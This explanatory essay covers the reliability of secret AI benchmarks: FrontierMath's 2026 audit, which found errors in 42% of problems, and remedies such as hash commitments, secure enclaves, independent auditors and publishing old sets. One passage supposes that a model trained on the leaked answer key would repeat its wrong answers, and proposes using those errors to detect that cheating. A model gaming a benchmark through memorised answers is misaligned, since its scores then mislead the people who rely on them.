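Mistakes in the questions are harder for outsiders to find. Expert mathematicians reviewed every FrontierMath problem before the test came out in November 2024. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that a second review found errors in about 5% of the problems in a random sample. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of all the problems but assumed a rate of 10% to be cautious.

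The real error rate was much higher. On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were right but promised a thorough human review before changing any scores. The audit found errors in 147 of the 350 problems, or 42%, and Epoch AI released the corrected version on June 12.

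| | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Problems after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes these as "small but critical errors". For example, a missing minus sign in an official answer makes the software mark every correct answer wrong. In *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*, abvx lists lost signs, off-by-one answers and faulty checking code, and adds that GPT-5.5 reportedly helped find many of the errors. The post cites no sources, and Epoch AI's notices mention AI assistance without naming a model.

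Epoch AI's notices also don't explain why so many errors lasted so long. One likely reason is that the problems are very hard to check. If 42% of the problems in the 2024 sample were faulty, the second reviewers missed about seven of every eight errors, though the rate in the sample may have been lower because the collection grew after that review. Another likely reason is that AI models were too weak to help. When they failed 98% of the problems, a different answer from a model was no reason to doubt the official one. By 2026, the best models were good enough that a disagreement was worth investigating.

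Secrecy also kept out other mathematicians who might have noticed errors, though publishing a problem does not guarantee that anyone will. One of FrontierMath's public problems contained a misstatement until January 2026, almost eleven months after the date on that public set. Several models had correctly answered the question as written, and the grading software had marked them wrong.

### What the corrections did to the scores

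Epoch AI reports that scores rose for all models, but the rankings stayed similar. Claude Fable 5 led the corrected version with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. The old version therefore ranked the models reasonably well but understated how much mathematics they could do.

The most striking reported change is for GPT-5.5 on Tier 4, from 35% to 73%. Neither figure comes directly from Epoch AI. Agentic Phenomenology's *AGI/ASI Frontiers* (2026), a news digest, gave 35.4% before the audit without naming the tester, and abvx gives about 72.5% afterwards. A score of 35.4% is 17 out of 48. Suppose the audit helped GPT-5.5 as much as it possibly could, so that the model had failed all 7 removed problems and all 12 corrected ones, and then solved all 12. Its new score would be

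(17 + 12) / (48 − 7) = 29/41 ≈ 71%

Even this best case falls just short of the reported 72.5%, so if both reported figures are right, something else, such as different settings or luck, must explain a little of the rise. The corrections could still explain most of it. GPT-5.5 may well have already solved most of the corrected problems and been marked wrong, especially if the reviewers looked for problems where a strong model disagreed with the official answer. That search would tend to miss errors that help the models, such as a wrong official answer that a model reaches by making the same mistake as the problem's author. The corrected scores might then be slightly too high.

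The audit also weakens some earlier conclusions. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that about 20% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 were too hard for the models of the time, after allowing for errors in 10%. The audit found that 43% of the problems in those tiers were faulty, so many that seemed too hard may just have had wrong answers. It also casts doubt on the comparison between problems whose solutions OpenAI had and those whose solutions it didn't. OpenAI's models did better on the held-out Tier 4 problems, possibly because fewer of those were faulty.

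The errors in the official answers could help detect cheating. A model that has learned the official answers will often repeat the wrong ones, which a model working out its own answers would rarely produce. Epoch AI could search its old logs for OpenAI models that repeated wrong answers to problems whose solutions OpenAI had. Outsiders can't run this search or check the 135 corrections, because almost all of the problems are still secret.

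Epoch AI has since begun to review other organizations' tests too. Stewart (2026) announced the project, Benchmark Reviews, in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*. It is meant to be a consistent source of information on the quality of AI benchmarks, and it classifies each test as verified, flawed or lacking enough information. A secret test is likely to fall into the last group unless its owner cooperates.

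### Fixing an answer in advance

Readers may also worry that a test's owner changed an official answer after seeing what the models wrote. The owner can rule this out by publishing a commitment, a code that fixes the answer without revealing it. The code comes from a hash function, a standard procedure that turns any text into a short string of characters. Nobody can feasibly recover the text from its code, or find two texts with the same code.

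1. The owner writes down the answer, a, and generates a long random string, r.
2. The owner joins them together, calculates c = hash(r, a), and publishes c somewhere it can't edit later.
3. The models take the test.
4. The owner publishes r and a. Anyone can put them through the same hash function and check that the result is c.

The random string stops people from finding the answer by testing guesses. Without it, if the answer is a whole number below a million, a computer can hash every candidate almost instantly and see which one matches. If the owner adds 256 random bits, there are 2^256 possible strings to try with each candidate, which is far too many for any computer.

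In *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, Pardasani and Singh (2026) propose using the same method for grading. An AI judge would commit to a score before being told which model wrote the answer. The commitment would go on a blockchain, a shared record that no single participant can rewrite. This would show that the judge did not change its score afterward, but the judge could still have identified the model from its writing.

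A commitment proves that the owner had chosen a particular answer by a particular time, but not that the answer is correct or that the owner never shared it with a developer. If Epoch AI had committed to all 350 of its original answers, every commitment would have checked out, including those for the faulty problems. An owner could also publish two commitments to different answers and later open only the convenient one, so it needs to publish a complete, numbered list of commitments before the test.

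Commitments would still be useful for a private set. If the owner published a separate commitment for each problem and its answer, it would have to publish a new one with every correction, so everyone could see how many problems had changed and when. The owner could also reveal a few problems chosen by lottery. With errors in 42% of the problems, ten random ones would include at least one faulty problem more than 99% of the time. Finding the mistake would still take somebody hours or days.

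### Secure hardware

Secure hardware can help show which model took the test and whether the grading software worked as described, which a commitment does not show. In the pilot where AVERI tested a Google model inside a secure enclave, the hardware proved to both sides which program it was running. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) argues that this is better than a promise not to store the questions, which depends on trust. The evaluator also doesn't need its own copy of the model.

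The hardware's proof, called an attestation, could also let readers confirm which model was tested and which program graded its answers, without seeing any questions. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service whose published policy lists the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and its standing instructions. An evaluator could publish a similar record with each score.

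Speed is becoming less of an obstacle. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that, with the right software and settings, models run almost as fast on protected chips as on unprotected ones. In medicine, the MedPerf platform already tests AI models on private data that never leaves the institution holding it.

Users still have to trust the companies that make the chips and run the data centres. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that commercial services of this kind are essentially joint products of these companies. When the developer being tested also owns the data centre, as Google often does, its separation from the test is less convincing. An enclave also doesn't correct errors in the answer key, so it would have marked FrontierMath's problems against the same wrong answers as any other computer.

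### Outside auditors and AEF-1

Somebody has to read a secret test to find its wrong answers. The owner could give a few experts access under a confidentiality agreement, have them solve a random sample of the problems and ask them to regrade some of the models' answers. If they found no errors in 30 problems, the 95% Wilson interval for the error rate would run from 0% to about 11%. Checking 30 problems that take a day each would be a lot of work, but it would have been enough to reveal an error rate anywhere near 42%, provided the experts were more thorough than FrontierMath's second reviewers.

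Most writing on outside audits concerns AI developers rather than the owners of tests, but some of the difficulties are the same. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that outside evaluators mostly have no more access than the public and depend on companies' goodwill. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends agreeing on access before a review begins, so the company can't restrict it when the evaluators start finding problems. It also warns against giving the company too much control over the evaluators' notes.

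The AI Evaluator Forum has tried to set a minimum standard for such work, called AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*). Version 1 is dated December 4, 2025, according to the references in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) applied AEF-1 to twelve evaluation projects, including joint tests by several countries. The contracts were not public, so the researchers judged the evaluators' access and independence from outward signs. They also found that AEF-1 fitted some projects imperfectly because it was designed for outside evaluations of developers' systems.

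A standard like this could help with a conflict of interest like the one over OpenAI's role in FrontierMath. It would help less with errors in the problems, since an independent evaluator with full access to a model can still grade its answers against an incorrect answer key.

Government bodies can also run secret tests, and they have no models to sell. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has launched a programme that evaluates models on data their developers have not seen, as reported in PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Canada's AI safety institute favours "selective disclosure", in which evaluators would explain the purpose and method of a test but withhold data that could be dangerous or could contaminate future models, according to a summary by its British counterpart, UK AISI.

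### Publishing old sets

Once the best models can solve nearly every problem in a private set, there is less reason to keep it secret. FrontierMath's Tier 4 has reached that point, since GPT-6 Astra missed only one of its private problems. Epoch AI would need OpenAI's permission to publish all the Tier 4 problems, along with the original versions and the models' answers, but doing so would let any mathematician check the corrections and regrade the old results.

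Publishing even a saturated test has drawbacks. Smaller and cheaper models still fail many of the problems, and once the problems are public, the test could no longer measure those models' progress reliably. Models might also learn methods from the published solutions that help with similar problems in newer private sets. An owner could limit these drawbacks by publishing a random part of the set each year and replacing it. Readers could then regularly check the quality of the problems while most of the set stayed secret.

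### When the model is no longer available

Even a fully published test may be impossible to repeat, because companies withdraw old models and sometimes change a model without changing its name. For example, OpenAI may have released a different version of o3 from the one it tested, so rerunning FrontierMath on the released model can't show whether the original 25% score was right.

Epoch AI found two faults in Tier 4 in January 2026 that show when this matters. One was in the grading software. Epoch AI still had the models' answers, so it regraded them and found that GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 had solved the problem. The other fault was in the question itself, which made the old answers useless. Epoch AI had to give the corrected question to every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4, which it could not have done for a model that no longer existed. The June audit raises the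 same difficulty for every corrected question whose wording changed.

Open-weight models are safer in this respect because anyone can keep a copy, but the company that runs the copy can affect the score. In *IB²*, Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026) ran the same open-weight model through two hosting companies on a secret test of office work. It scored 26.12 with the first and 62.25 with the second. An investigation found that the first host accepted only 4 images at a time, although some tasks needed 13, and that the second cut off long answers. The researchers, who work for the AI company Iterate.ai, then found a third host that met all their requirements. They won't name it because its terms of use forbid benchmarking, and they acknowledge that outsiders can't reproduce the result they got with it.

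Secrecy can make this worse by limiting the choice of host. To protect the FrontierMath questions, Epoch AI ran DeepSeek-V3.2 through another company, Fireworks. The model did as well on public tests through Fireworks as through DeepSeek's own service. But Fireworks produced so many errors that Epoch AI used only 100 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, which made the score less precise.

A test can also depend on a model that it isn't testing. K-Bench uses GPT-4o both to play the patients and to grade the conversations. Vowels and colleagues always use the same judge so that scores stay comparable, but even they could not repeat the test exactly if OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. They would have to use old transcripts and the clinicians' ratings to show that a new judge gave the same marks.

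Testers can prepare for a model becoming unavailable by saving every answer along with the exact version of the model, the settings and the date. Epoch AI publishes the full logs for many of its tests, and plans to link each run to the exact version of the code that produced it. Logs let others regrade its answers later, but not find out how the model would have done on different questions. Similarly, anyone can recheck a proof in Lean years later, but nobody can measure how often a model would have found that proof once the model is unavailable.
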